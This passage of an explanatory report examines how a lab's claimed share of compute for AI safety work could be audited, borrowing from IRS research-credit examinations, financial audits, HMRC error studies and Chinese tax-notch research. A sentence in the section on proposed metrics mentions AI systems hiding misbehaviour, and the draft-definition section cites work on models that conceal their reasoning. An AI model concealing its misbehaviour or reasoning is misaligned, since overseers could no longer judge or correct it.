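# Auditing an AI lab's stated safety share of compute: what tax and financial audits of research spending offer

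## The claim to be checked and the audits that resemble it

A safety share is the fraction of an AI developer's computing power that the developer says went to safety work. This computing power, called compute, comes from very large numbers of specialised chips that developers buy or rent to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. It is often measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Safety work includes research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and the monitoring of systems already in use, but no law or professional standard defines exactly what counts.

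People outside the laboratories want to know what share of compute goes to safety because compute is costly, and a developer that gives more of it to safety has less for building more capable models. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to safety research, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled the commitment and turned down its safety team's requests for compute.

Tax authorities and financial auditors have long dealt with similar claims. The United States has offered a tax credit for research since 1981, and a company that claims it has to show that it spent the money on the right kind of research. Financial auditors check every year whether a company has put its costs under the right headings. Neither profession designed its methods for GPU-hours, but both know a good deal about how companies behave when one category of spending carries a reward.

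### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week of July went to safety work. The figure comes from its post of 17 September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Soni reported it for Reuters the same day in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The post gives three measurements: the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI systems perform, how well its staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates its compute, which includes the 6% figure.

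The sample week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Both dates were Mondays, so the week has seven or eight days, depending on whether the last one counts. An auditor would ask about that first (auditors call this cut-off), and then ask the more important question of who chose the week and when. The timing matters because a developer will show a low safety share in the middle of a big training run, but may show a high one a month later, when it is testing the finished model.

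Anthropic describes its figures as conservative because, in Soni's account, it counted all compute for work that advances safety and capability equally as capability work. This rule lowers the safety share, but whether the overall figure errs low depends on how the company counted jobs that lean towards safety without being purely safety work, which the rule does not cover. If a developer counts all the compute for such jobs as safety, the total includes hours that also made the model more capable, and these could outweigh the compute that the rule excluded.

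Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that compute is an imperfect measure of what a company invests in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A laboratory with a strong group of theorists would score lower on this measure than its effort deserves.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, about 12%, measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today all report it as the safety share of the compute used for research that AI systems carry out themselves. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* for Bloomberg, wrote more loosely that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, instead reported 12% as the share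 of all AI research compute used by AI-driven research.

The first reading has wider support and is probably right, but there is some evidence for the second. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed two possible uses for tracking compute, to reserve some of it for safety work and to limit how much AI research agents may use. Figures of 6% for safety work and 12% for research agents would fit those two uses.

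The 6% figure is not in dispute, but the readings of the 12% have different consequences. If safety takes 12% of the AI-driven pool and 6% of the total, the pool can be at most half of the total. If the pool were a quarter of the total, safety would take 4% of the rest. On the EconoTimes reading, the pool is 12% of the total and its safety share is unknown. An examiner with access to the job records could quickly determine which reading is correct.

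Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" would also change the numerator of the fraction. Monitoring uses compute for as long as AI agents are running. The amount grows with the number of agents, so a developer could double it without doing any more safety research.

For now, the only support for the number is Anthropic's own statement. The company plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. It lists monitoring such metrics among their tasks. Certifying a metric is more demanding than monitoring it, because a certifier has to be able to say whether the number is wrong and by how much.

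### Other figures and proposals

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is an overhead, and converting it into a safety share requires knowing how much work the system covers. A job of 1,000 GPU-hours would need another 200 for monitoring, and 200 out of 1,200 is just under 17%. If the system covered only a tenth of the company's research compute, monitoring would take about 2% of the total, and the company could truthfully quote any of the three percentages.

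Researchers had asked for figures on compute before Anthropic published any. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for how far AI systems have taken over AI research and the effects of that. The twelfth metric is compute distribution, which they consider relatively straightforward for companies to track. They suggest that governments build systems to collect this data confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and that outside organisations start by estimating it from public sources. They would let companies share commercially sensitive metrics only with a small group, such as third-party auditors or key government officials.

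Chan and colleagues want compute distribution mainly as a sign of how far companies have automated AI research. To compare the progress of safety and capability research, they turn to other evidence, including tests of AI systems on research tasks, controlled trials, staff surveys and headcount. They have reason to keep the two questions apart, because safety is harder to measure than capability, and AI systems that hide misbehaviour could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving at all. A safety share measures only the compute that goes into the research, so an auditor could confirm every hour of it without learning whether the work produced any knowledge. The research credit has the same limit by design, since a failed experiment can qualify as readily as a successful one.

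*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) later proposed more than a metric. Companies would log every workload, publish how their compute is divided, and have a third party verify the division.

### How a tax examination works

The research credit reduces the federal income tax of companies that increase their research, with each dollar of credit cutting the tax by a dollar. The company claims the credit, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks the claim. Only certain costs, called qualified research expenses, count towards the credit. They are wages, supplies, computer rental, and payments to outside researchers.

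The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) sets out the examiner's work in order. The IRS vouches for the guide only up to June 2005, so details of the form and the law may have changed, but the sequence is still instructive.

The examiner starts with Form 6765, on which the company reports its research expenses by type, and compares those expenses with the years before and after. A jump with no matching change in the business is a reason to look further. The examiner then reconciles the form with the workpapers, which show the calculations behind it, and asks the company to explain any difference.

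The workpapers also show how the company gathered its costs. Some companies count whole departments, and the examiner asks them for a detailed description of each department. Others build the claim project by project, and the examiner asks them for a detailed description of each project and a list of the products or processes that the projects relate to. An AI laboratory has the same choice. It can classify its jobs one at a time, or it can count everything that its safety team ran, which is quick but includes any other work the team did and misses safety work by other teams.

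For the examination itself the IRS recommends five steps:

1. Review the computation of the credit.
2. Check that each expense is of a kind that the law allows.
3. Decide whether the activity was qualified research.
4. Check that the company treated earlier years in the same way.
5. Test the records.

The fourth step matters because the credit rewards an increase over a base amount, so a company can report growth that didn't happen by counting generously this year and strictly in the base years. A safety share published at intervals would have the same problem if the developer's definition changed between reports. Mint reports that Anthropic intends to publish its metrics regularly, and the first increase will raise the question of whether the share rose or the definition changed.

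The third step requires knowledge that an ordinary tax examiner lacks. If the work is highly technical, the IRS advises examiners to consider asking for an engineer or an outside expert, ideally one familiar with both the company's technology and its industry. The IRS also employs computer audit specialists, who extract ledger and payroll data and help design samples.

Before the plan is final, the examiner meets the company and asks who prepared the workpapers and whether they used estimates, interviews, surveys, samples, or documents. The examiner also asks whether the company made those documents while the research was going on. If the company surveyed its staff, the examiner asks for the questionnaires, the answers, and any accompanying instructions. If it interviewed staff, the examiner may want documents that support what they said.

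An examiner asks for all this in a written information document request, and can issue a summons if the company refuses. The IRS requires a company that seeks the credit after filing its original return to state each ground of its claim in detail, give the facts behind it, and sign under penalties of perjury. If the claim doesn't meet these requirements, the IRS tells its managers to return it and delay the examination until the company has corrected it.

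The IRS advice that carries over most directly to compute concerns the ready-made studies, several volumes long, that companies often give examiners to explain the method behind a claim. Examiners have generally found that these studies fail to show that the company incurred the expenses in question. The IRS also warns that an examiner who challenges only the method will often lose, because adjustments on that basis "stand little chance of being sustained in Appeals or in court" (Appeals is the agency's own office for reviewing disputes). It therefore tells examiners to decide independently what evidence the claim needs and to request it, including the study's back-up files and any analysis of how risky the company thought its own positions were.

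A developer's methodology note on its safety share would be equivalent to the binder. It would help an examiner decide where to look, but it would not establish that any GPU-hours went where the developer says they did.

### How a financial-statement audit works

When a company's managers publish its accounts, they assert, among other things, that every cost is under the right heading. An accounting firm, paid by the company, examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. Investors and lenders rely on the audited accounts, and a serious error can lead to a restatement, lawsuits and action by the securities regulator.

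The heading under which a company books a cost matters because it affects the ratios that investors watch. For example, a company that books the cost of running AI chips as research, rather than as a cost of serving customers, reports a higher gross margin but the same total profit. Where accounting rules let the company treat part of the cost as building an asset, such as software for its own use, this year's profit rises and the company expenses that part in instalments later. Moving existing spending into a favoured category without changing the work is relabelling, and auditors look for it in either direction.

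The auditor first learns how the company's systems assign costs and where mistakes are most likely, and sets a materiality threshold, the size above which an error would change a reader's judgement. The auditor then traces ledger entries back to the invoices, contracts or timesheets behind them, to check that the costs are real and recorded in the right place, and traces invoices and timesheets forward to the ledger to find anything the company left out. An audit of a safety share would need both tests. Tracing the claimed safety hours back to their source would catch capability work labelled as safety, and tracing forward from the chips would catch research hours missing from the total, which make the share look larger.

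A financial auditor cannot issue a summons, but it can qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and either is serious trouble for a listed company. The auditor is also in an awkward position because its client is the company it examines, while the IRS works for the government, which loses money if the claim is too high. A developer that invites evaluators in is closer to an audit client than to a taxpayer under examination.

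An audit opinion covers the accounts as a whole, and auditors usually set materiality against a broad figure such as profit or revenue, so a clean opinion does not certify any single line, such as research spending. To certify one number, an accountant would need a separate engagement with a materiality threshold suited to that number.

### The five parts of a claim

In one quarter, a hypothetical AI lab uses 10,000,000 GPU-hours for research and development and 5,000,000 for serving customers. It claims 600,000 GPU-hours as safety work and publishes a safety share of 6%.

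A lab's claim about its safety share of compute can be broken down into a definition, a record, a division of shared costs, a total and a test, as can a claim for the research tax credit or a line in a set of accounts.

| Part | Research-credit claim | Cost line in the accounts | The invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Tests in the tax code | Accounting standards | Its own description of safety work |
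| Record | Workpapers, ledger, project files | Ledger, invoices, timesheets | A compute ledger: every job, with size, owner and stated purpose |
| Division of shared costs | The part of an employee's pay that went to qualified research | Rent, staff and equipment costs spread over departments | A rule for jobs that serve safety and capability together |
| Total | Expenses that reconcile with the form and the ledger | All costs in the ledger | 10,000,000 GPU-hours of research and development |
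| Test | IRS examiner, with engineers and samples | Outside accounting firm, with samples | None yet |

Because safety work is a small part of research compute, the safety share is more sensitive to errors in the safety figure than to errors in the total. If the laboratory moves 100,000 GPU-hours of other research into the safety column, which is 1% of its research compute, the share rises from 6% to 7%. If it instead leaves those hours out of the total, the share rises only to about 6.1%. The share also depends on which total is used. As a share of all 15,000,000 of the laboratory's GPU-hours, safety work is 4%, even with every hour labelled correctly.

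The definition of safety work, the compute ledger and the rule for dividing shared runs depend on one another. A careful definition is of little use if the ledger records only which team launched each job. Even a very good ledger will not help with a run that both trains a model and tests a safeguard unless the lab has a rule for dividing its compute.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Claiming the research tax credit is voluntary, but a company that claims it loses control over what the examiner sees. A developer that publishes a safety share keeps that control. It picks the week, the unit and the wording, and it can stop publishing at any time. Anthropic's evaluators would have wide access, but only at Anthropic's invitation.

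Qualified research is also much more clearly defined than safety compute. Congress wrote the tests for qualified research into the tax code, and the Treasury and the courts have spent decades adding detail, so a company that stretches the definition has some idea of its limits. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for measurements like the safety share of compute. Two labs with identical ledgers could therefore honestly report shares of 3% and 12%.

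The evidence also differs. A tax claim traces back to payments, and much of the paper trail involves another party, such as an employee's payslip or a contractor's invoice. But a GPU-hour on a lab's own chips may leave no record outside the lab's own logs.

The burden of proof may matter most in practice. In a US tax dispute, the company generally has to prove that it qualifies for the credit. The examiner does not have to show what the work really was, and the company is likely to lose the credit for any cost it cannot support. No such rule applies to a voluntary figure. Suppose an evaluator doubts that 50,000 of the invented laboratory's 600,000 claimed GPU-hours were safety work, and the records are too thin to tell. If the laboratory had to prove its claim, its safety hours would fall to 550,000 and the share would fall from 6% to 5.5%. Because it does not have to, it can keep counting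 the 50,000 hours as safety work.

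## How much mislabelling to expect

Before testing any records, an auditor estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong and in which direction, because the estimate determines how much testing to do and where. No outside examiner has audited a safety share and published the result, so the estimate has to start from similar claims. The British tax authority has audited randomly chosen claims for research tax relief, and economists have studied Chinese companies that got a tax cut only if their research spending reached a set level.

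### Random checks in the UK

UK companies can reduce their tax, or in some cases receive cash, by claiming relief for research and development. The work must seek an advance in science or technology and tackle an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve. Until 2024, one scheme served small and medium-sized companies, and another, the expenditure credit, served mainly large ones. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which runs the reliefs, at first estimated that 3.6% of the money was lost to error and fraud in 2020–21.

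HMRC (2023) replaced that estimate, which had been made without opening the claim files, after its compliance officers fully audited a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies. The new figure for the same year's claims was 16.7%, or £1.13 billion. In the small-company scheme, the estimated rate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

About half of the claims contained an error. In a quarter of those examined, the company had done no qualifying research, although HMRC had no specific sign that it was attempting fraud. In another 19%, the company had done real research but claimed too much for it, and in 2% it had misread the technical rules. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of claims, but it counted only those where a caseworker had evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* describes the split between error and fraud as unknown.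 An auditor of a safety share can leave that question open at first, because an honest mistake inflates the figure as much as a deliberate one.

A further random sample gave similar results for 2021–22, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). Later estimates in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) show that the rate then fell.

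| Year | Small-company scheme | Expenditure credit | All research relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, before random audits | 5.5% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 2020–21, with random audits | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 2025–26, projected, with successor schemes | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The figures for 2023–24 are based on 350 claims that small and medium-sized companies filed between November 2023 and February 2024. HMRC had finished its enquiries into 334 of them when it made the estimate, and in 109 of those, or 33%, it had found at least some spending that did not qualify. With so few cases, HMRC's range for the overall rate is wide, from 3.8% to 11.1%. The 5.3% for 2025–26 is a projection of the same results onto later spending, and HMRC calls it illustrative.

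HMRC had tightened its controls considerably by then. From August 2023 a company had to claim digitally, describe its projects on a new form, name an officer responsible for the claim and identify any adviser who had helped. Until then, about half of claimants had sent no supporting information. HMRC also increased its staff working on research claims from around 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500, and it checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, up from 10% the year before.

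The government had meanwhile made the small-company scheme less generous, which gave companies less reason to stretch a claim. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, though HMRC believes the form helped. The drop in claims is consistent with that. Companies made 83,240 claims for 2021–22 and 65,690 for the following year. HMRC found that the value of claims fell most where spending was under £20,000 and in sectors where it would not expect much research, such as hospitality and the arts. Some companies may have decided not to claim once they had to describe a project.

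Even the lower rate is too high for the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government departments. He has qualified his opinion on this spending every year since 2019–20, meaning he signed the accounts with a stated exception. He is now considering raising the threshold from 1%, because reducing error below that level might cost more than it saved.

Some tax advisers object to the random audits. *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*, an adviser's article in *Taxation*, criticises them for catching genuine claims as well as bad ones. The audits do burden honest companies, but a sample without plausible claims could not measure how common error is. In 2023–24, 77% of HMRC's ordinary checks, which mostly go to claims that look risky, ended in an adjustment. The random audits of claims from that year found error in 33%. An evaluator who looked only at a laboratory's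 most doubtful jobs would overestimate its error rate in the same way.

### Which claims go wrong

Larger companies tend to have much lower error rates. In the random audits for 2021–22, companies that had spent over £1 million on the claimed research wrongly received 12% of their relief, compared with 53% for those that had spent between £50,000 and £75,000. The rate is lower still for large businesses, which HMRC assesses separately. Experienced caseworkers reviewed the papers for 106 of their claims and found a rate of 1.3% for 2023–24. HMRC's older method, which relied on assumptions about large companies' taxes in general, had given 0.8% for the year before. Both rates are low, but once again the estimate rose when people checked individual claims.

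For 2021–22, 64% of the value claimed by first-time claimants was wrong, against 21% for companies that had claimed before. The year before, the rates were 38% and 22%. Experience probably teaches companies what qualifies, and HMRC's enquiries may also weed out some that should never have claimed.

Vague definitions explain less of the error in the UK figures than one might expect. Few companies went wrong on a fine point of law. The error rates were highest in trades that have little to do with research. Hotels, restaurants and caterers claimed 91% of their relief wrongly in 2021–22, compared with 15% for manufacturers, who face plenty of borderline cases. Much of the error therefore came from people who had not applied the definition at all, or had relied on somebody else to apply it.

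That person was often an adviser paid a share of the relief. HMRC illustrates this with a small restaurant business whose adviser asks a few questions, decides that developing recipes counts as research, and takes £1,600 of the £4,000 relief in fees. A year later the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. An adviser paid this way gains from every pound added to the claim, while the company carries the risk that the claim will fail.

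HMRC's figures do not clearly show that using an adviser leads to more wrong claims. In 2020–21, companies with a specialist adviser claimed 25% of their relief wrongly, compared with 24% for companies without one. The next year the figures were 28% and 21%, but among claims for over £500,000 of spending, companies with advisers had a slightly lower error rate. The comparison also groups advisers on fixed fees with those paid by results, and companies with weak cases may be more likely to hire an adviser.

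The evidence about who receives the money is stronger. More than 90% of the claims that were fraudulent or showed a marker of fraud used a nominee bank account, which let the relief go to someone other than the claimant. HMRC has since stopped advisers, with limited exceptions, from collecting their clients' payments this way, partly to reduce the incentive to overstate claims.

An AI lab is unlikely to hand its compute ledger to a consultant on commission, but it can give its own staff a similar incentive. If chips are scarce and the lab reserves some for safety work, as Anthropic has discussed doing, a researcher has a reason to describe a borderline experiment as safety work, regardless of what the company plans to publish. So does a manager whose bonus depends on the safety share. Neither has to lie outright, because many experiments have some bearing on safety and whoever fills in the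 purpose field chooses which aspect to mention.

### What a threshold does

UK relief grows with each pound claimed. China's InnoCom programme instead gave companies the full cut in their corporate income tax rate once their research spending passed a certain fraction of their sales, and no cut below that point (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016). Economists call a jump of this kind a notch.

Suppose companies that spend at least 5% of sales on research have their tax rate cut by ten percentage points. A company with sales of 100 million yuan and taxable profits of 10 million spends 4.6 million on research. Another 400,000 yuan would save it a million yuan in tax. It could spend that amount on extra research, or it could relabel 400,000 yuan of office costs as research. A company with the same sales that spent only 1 million on research would be 4 million short and might not try. Researchers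 who suspect relabelling look for bunching, which means unusually many companies just above the threshold and too few just below it.

Bunching by itself cannot distinguish new research from relabelled spending, but a company's other costs can help. Hiring more scientists raises research spending and leaves administrative spending roughly unchanged, whereas relabelling administrative costs as research raises research spending and lowers administrative spending by the same amount. In a summary of their work, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) report evidence that companies relabelled some administrative spending as research. They used a 2008 corporate tax reform and thresholds that varied with a company's sales.

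Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research. They combined tax records with a structural model, a set of equations describing how companies weigh the costs and rewards of their choices. One of the four economists, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, told the Duke Chronicle that companies were "gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018).

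The 24.2% is close to HMRC's 24.4% for small companies, but the two figures measure different things. HMRC's officers checked claims one by one and counted everything that did not qualify, including honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues inferred deliberate relabelling from patterns across many companies, so their figure depends on how well their model describes companies' behaviour. Unlike HMRC's checks, their study also shows how companies responded to the reward. Part of the increase in reported research was genuine, and they estimate that doubling research would raise productivity by 9%.

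Companies also have reasons to relabel costs when no tax is at stake, because investors watch the separate lines of the income statement. Accountants call this classification shifting. For example, a company might book an ordinary running cost as a one-off charge. Total profit stays the same, so an auditor who only checks that the accounts add up will miss it. A safety share can be misstated in the same way, since a laboratory could move 100,000 GPU-hours from one research heading to another and the compute ledger would still balance.

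### Applying the rates to a laboratory

The UK rates are fractions of the relief claimed, so they apply to the invented laboratory's 600,000 claimed safety hours, not to all 10,000,000 of its research hours. The table shows the results for several of these rates, with the mislabelled hours counted as other research, so the total stays the same.

| UK rate borrowed | Share of claim in error | GPU-hours mislabelled | Corrected safety share |
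|---|---|---|---|
| Large businesses, 2023–24 | 1.3% | 7,800 | 5.9% |
| All research relief, 2023–24 | 6.4% | 38,400 | 5.6% |
| Small-company scheme, 2023–24 | 11.1% | 66,600 | 5.3% |
| Small-company scheme, 2020–21 | 24.4% | 146,400 | 4.5% |

A published figure of "about 6%" would still be correct after the first two corrections, because anything from 5.5% to 6% rounds to 6%. The laboratory could mislabel up to 50,000 GPU-hours, about 8% of the safety compute it claimed, without making the published figure wrong.

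A first examiner would do better to expect an error rate above 10% than to borrow the lowest rate, that of large British businesses. AI developers are like those businesses in being large and technically competent, and they do carry out research, unlike many of the restaurants. But large British businesses owe some of their accuracy to supervision. HMRC assigns each of the largest ones a compliance manager and reviews every research claim they make. A laboratory publishing a safety share has no such supervisor and, like all its competitors, is in the position of a first-time claimant. Another reason to expect a higher rate is that HMRC's own estimates were too low for as long as it relied on assumptions.

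The definition of safety work complicates any such estimate. HMRC can call a claim wrong because Parliament has defined what qualifies. A laboratory that writes its own definition can make its error rate very low by making the definition broad. If it counted all work on making models more reliable as safety work, an examiner applying that definition might find almost no mislabelled jobs, but the 6% would mean much less than readers supposed.

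### Whether a public target would cause bunching

A target of 20% or 25% could act as a notch even without a tax cut attached, if regulators, journalists or customers treated 20% as a pass and 19% as a failure. The pressure to relabel would fall mostly on laboratories near the target. The invented laboratory, at 6%, would need another 1,400,000 GPU-hours of safety work to reach 20%, and relabelling that much would be hard to hide from its own staff. A laboratory of the same size at 19% would need only 100,000, which is 1% of its research compute and could be a single large experiment with a debatable purpose.

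The laboratory could also raise its safety share by reducing the total. Its 1,900,000 safety hours are 19% of the total, and they would be 20% if it reclassified 500,000 GPU-hours of other research as product work and excluded them. That takes five times as many hours as relabelling other research as safety, but no work is falsely labelled as safety.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge shows how the wording of a target can leave room for argument even when no records are altered. The company later described the pledge as at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured, for AI safety. That wording fixes the total at the compute secured by the time of the pledge, so a company that kept buying chips could meet it with a shrinking share of its current compute. Fortune reported that the company turned down a particular team's requests for compute, but "AI safety" covers more than that team's work.

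Bunching would be difficult to detect among AI developers. Chen and colleagues could look for patterns across a large number of Chinese companies, but only a few developers train the most advanced models, and three laboratories at just over 20% would be too few to show a pattern. An examiner would have to look at how each laboratory's share changed over time. If the share stood at 17% for most of a quarter and then climbed to 20.3% in the last two weeks, the examiner would have reason to check the jobs from those weeks and any changes to the labels on older jobs.

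The Chinese results suggest that a target would produce some real safety work too. But a laboratory short of its target could also use up compute by running the same safety test fifty times where five would do. Every GPU-hour would be correctly labelled, so an audit of labels would not catch this. Graduated credit, where 19% earns nearly as much approval as 20%, would weaken the temptation for a laboratory just below the target to inflate its share, though it would leave every laboratory with a small reason to round up.

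### Reasons to report too little

HMRC's error rates count relief that companies should not have received. They don't measure how much eligible research companies never claimed for, so they can't be used to estimate understatement. A laboratory's stated safety share could still be too low, for several reasons.

The most ordinary reason safety work goes unlabelled is that staff do not fill in the label. An engineer on a product team who tests a model for dangerous behaviour before a release may leave the job under the product's name because nobody has asked for anything else. If the invented laboratory had missed 100,000 GPU-hours of such work within its research total, its true share would be 7%. If it had also wrongly included 100,000 hours of capability work, the two errors would cancel and the published 6% would be correct. An examiner should therefore estimate the errors in each direction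 separately before combining them, because they may not cancel the next quarter and the published share could then be badly wrong.

A cautious counting rule also lowers the figure, as Anthropic's treatment of evenly balanced work does for its 6%. A company that expects scrutiny has a practical reason to be cautious, because if an outsider later finds a mistake, having claimed too little is less embarrassing than having claimed too much. Its lawyers may well prefer caution for the same reason.

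Commercial pressure can also lead a developer to understate its safety share. Investors may prefer to hear that scarce chips are going into better models, and a developer competing for customers may not want to advertise how much its safeguards cost to run. It can book monitoring under ordinary operating costs, where it attracts little notice.

Finally, a low starting point helps a laboratory that expects to face a target based on improvement, just as it helps a company claiming the US research credit. Suppose the invented laboratory's true share is 7% in two successive quarters. If it leaves the unlabelled jobs alone in the first quarter and reports 6%, then labels such jobs properly in the second and reports 7%, it can announce an increase of one-sixth without running any more safety work. An examiner who tested only the second quarter would find nothing wrong, because the 7% figure is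 accurate.

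## Defining what counts as safety work

Most people would accept that safety work is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, but two examiners using only that definition would often disagree about whether a particular job qualifies. Congress had the same difficulty with the word "research" and defined it with tests that an examiner can apply to the facts of a project.

### The four tests for research

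The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) list four tests, and a company must pass all of them separately for each business component. A business component is a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company will sell, lease, license or use in its own business.

The eligible expenditure test requires that the tax code treat the cost as a domestic research or experimental cost. The pay of engineers who design the shape of a barge's hull would pass, but the cost of advertising the finished barge would not.

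The shipyard passes the technological information test only if it is trying to discover something that rests on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences. Forecasting demand for barges doesn't qualify, however uncertain the answer.

Under the business component test, the shipyard must tie its claim to a specific component, such as the barge, rather than to "better engineering." A new method of welding the barge needs its own claim, because the IRS treats a production process as a component separate from the product.

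The process-of-experimentation test is often the hardest to pass. The shipyard must start with something it does not know, such as whether a lighter hull will be strong enough, and then compare alternatives by calculation, simulation or trial. Substantially all of its research activities for the barge must be part of this process and aim at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

### The 80% rule and the shrink-back rule

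A Treasury regulation sets "substantially all" at 80% of the research activities for the component. The company can measure that share by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently. If the shipyard spends $1 million on research activities for the barge, the barge passes if $850,000 of that goes to experimentation, but fails if only $700,000 does. If the barge passes, the other $150,000 can count too, provided that it is a research cost and no exclusion applies.

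If the barge as a whole fails the four tests, part of it may still qualify under the shrink-back rule in the IRS audit guide. The shipyard applies the tests again to the most significant smaller part of the component, then to a part of that part, until something passes or nothing smaller is left. If the hull accounts for $500,000 of the research, and $450,000 of that went to experimentation, the hull reaches 90% and qualifies without the rest of the barge.

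Little Sandy Coal, whose subsidiary built ships, lost its credit over the 80% fraction. It had claimed the credit for new vessels, relying partly on how much of their design was new. The Tax Court ruled against it in 2021 because the 80% applies to what employees did, not to how much of the vessel was new. Calculating the fraction requires a figure for experimentation on each vessel and another for all the research activities on it. The company had estimates but no sound way to calculate the fraction. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2023.

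An AI lab could lose a claim in the same way if it proved that a safeguard was new and worked well but could not show how much of the project's compute went into it.

### Exclusions

The law also excludes some work that could pass the four tests but that Congress did not want to subsidise. The exclusions that the IRS lists include research after commercial production has begun, adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, duplicating an existing product, and surveys. They also include research outside the United States and its territories, research in the social sciences, arts or humanities, and research that somebody else funds.

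An exclusion reduces disputes because the examiner no longer has to judge the quality or difficulty of the work. Once a shipyard has started commercial production of a barge, further research on that barge doesn't qualify, even if the engineers are still solving hard problems.

Despite the exclusion for internal-use software, a program that a company develops for its own administration, such as a payroll system, can qualify if it is innovative, carries significant economic risk and has no commercial equivalent that the company could buy and use without major changes. If software serves both administration and outside users, the IRS presumes that it is internal, except for any part that the company can show serves only outside users.

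This approach would suit jobs that serve both safety and capability. These jobs would count as capability work unless the laboratory could identify a part that served only safety. How to divide the compute that remains mixed is a separate problem.

Companies like to describe costly items as prototypes, but the IRS tells its examiners that the label is "not controlling" because the word appears in neither the relevant law nor the regulations. Similarly, a project should not count as safety work just because a lab calls it "alignment", the usual term for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

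### Definitions in accounting and statistics

International Accounting Standard 38 (IAS 38), which covers intangible assets such as software, requires accountants to separate a research phase from a development phase. Research is planned investigation to gain new knowledge, and the company records its cost as an expense when it is incurred. Development applies knowledge to the design of a new or improved product before commercial production or use begins.

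A company has to record development spending as an asset once it can show how the project's result will bring in money, and that the project is technically feasible, that it intends to finish the project and has the resources to do so, that it can use or sell the result, and that it can measure the cost reliably. If it cannot separate research from development, it has to treat all the spending as research, so poor records cannot help it report a higher profit this year. If a laboratory could not classify a job, an equivalent rule for compute would count it as capability work.

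The OECD's Frascati Manual gives statisticians a definition of research and development that works across countries. Under its five criteria, the work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, and its results must be transferable or reproducible. The manual covers the social sciences and humanities, which the US research tax credit excludes. This broader coverage is better for AI safety, since a study of how people come to trust a chatbot's false answers may be social science and is plainly relevant.

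The Frascati criteria also separate research from routine operation. Developing a new way to detect a misbehaving AI agent could meet all five criteria, but running the finished detector every day would not, because its operators are no longer trying to learn anything new.

### A draft definition for compute

Public targets have covered very different ranges of work. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Work to stop a current model from giving biased loan advice would fit Bengio and colleagues' category but hardly OpenAI's.

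The four research tests can be adapted to compute as follows.

| Research-credit test | Equivalent for safety compute | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible expenditure | Chips ran the job during the period | Chips that stood idle in reserve for the safety team |
| Technological information | The job addresses a named way in which an AI system could cause harm | A run to "improve model quality" |
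| Business component | The hours belong to a named safeguard, evaluation or research question | Everything the safety team ran in March |
| Process of experimentation | At least 80% of the component's hours went to studying the harm or preventing it | A long training run with a short safety test at the end |

Suppose the invented laboratory has a 100,000-hour project on how a model reasons. It spends 70,000 hours looking for signs that the model conceals its reasons, and 30,000 studying why it makes mistakes in arithmetic. The project as a whole doesn't qualify as safety work, because only 70% of its hours went to concealment. The laboratory can then shrink the claim back to the work on concealment and count those 70,000 hours, if its compute ledger records the two kinds of work separately.

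The 80% threshold allows some capability work to count as safety work. If every safety project stood at exactly 80%, only 480,000 of the laboratory's 600,000 claimed hours would be safety work. That is 4.8% of its research compute, but an examiner applying the rule would have to accept the claimed 6%.

The laboratory could also exploit the threshold by combining projects. A 100,000-hour project that is 60% safety work falls below the threshold by itself. If the laboratory merges it with another of the same size that is entirely safety work, the combined project reaches 80% and all 200,000 hours count. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to fix the boundaries of its projects before the work starts.

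The invented lab could also publish a list of its projects. For tax years beginning after 2025, companies that have to complete a new section of the research-credit form must list their business components in order of size, until they cover 80% of their research expenses or reach 50 components. (This 80% is a reporting rule, unrelated to "substantially all".) On a similar list, the lab would include the projects that account for at least 480,000 of its safety hours, or its 50 largest.

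### The line between safety and capability

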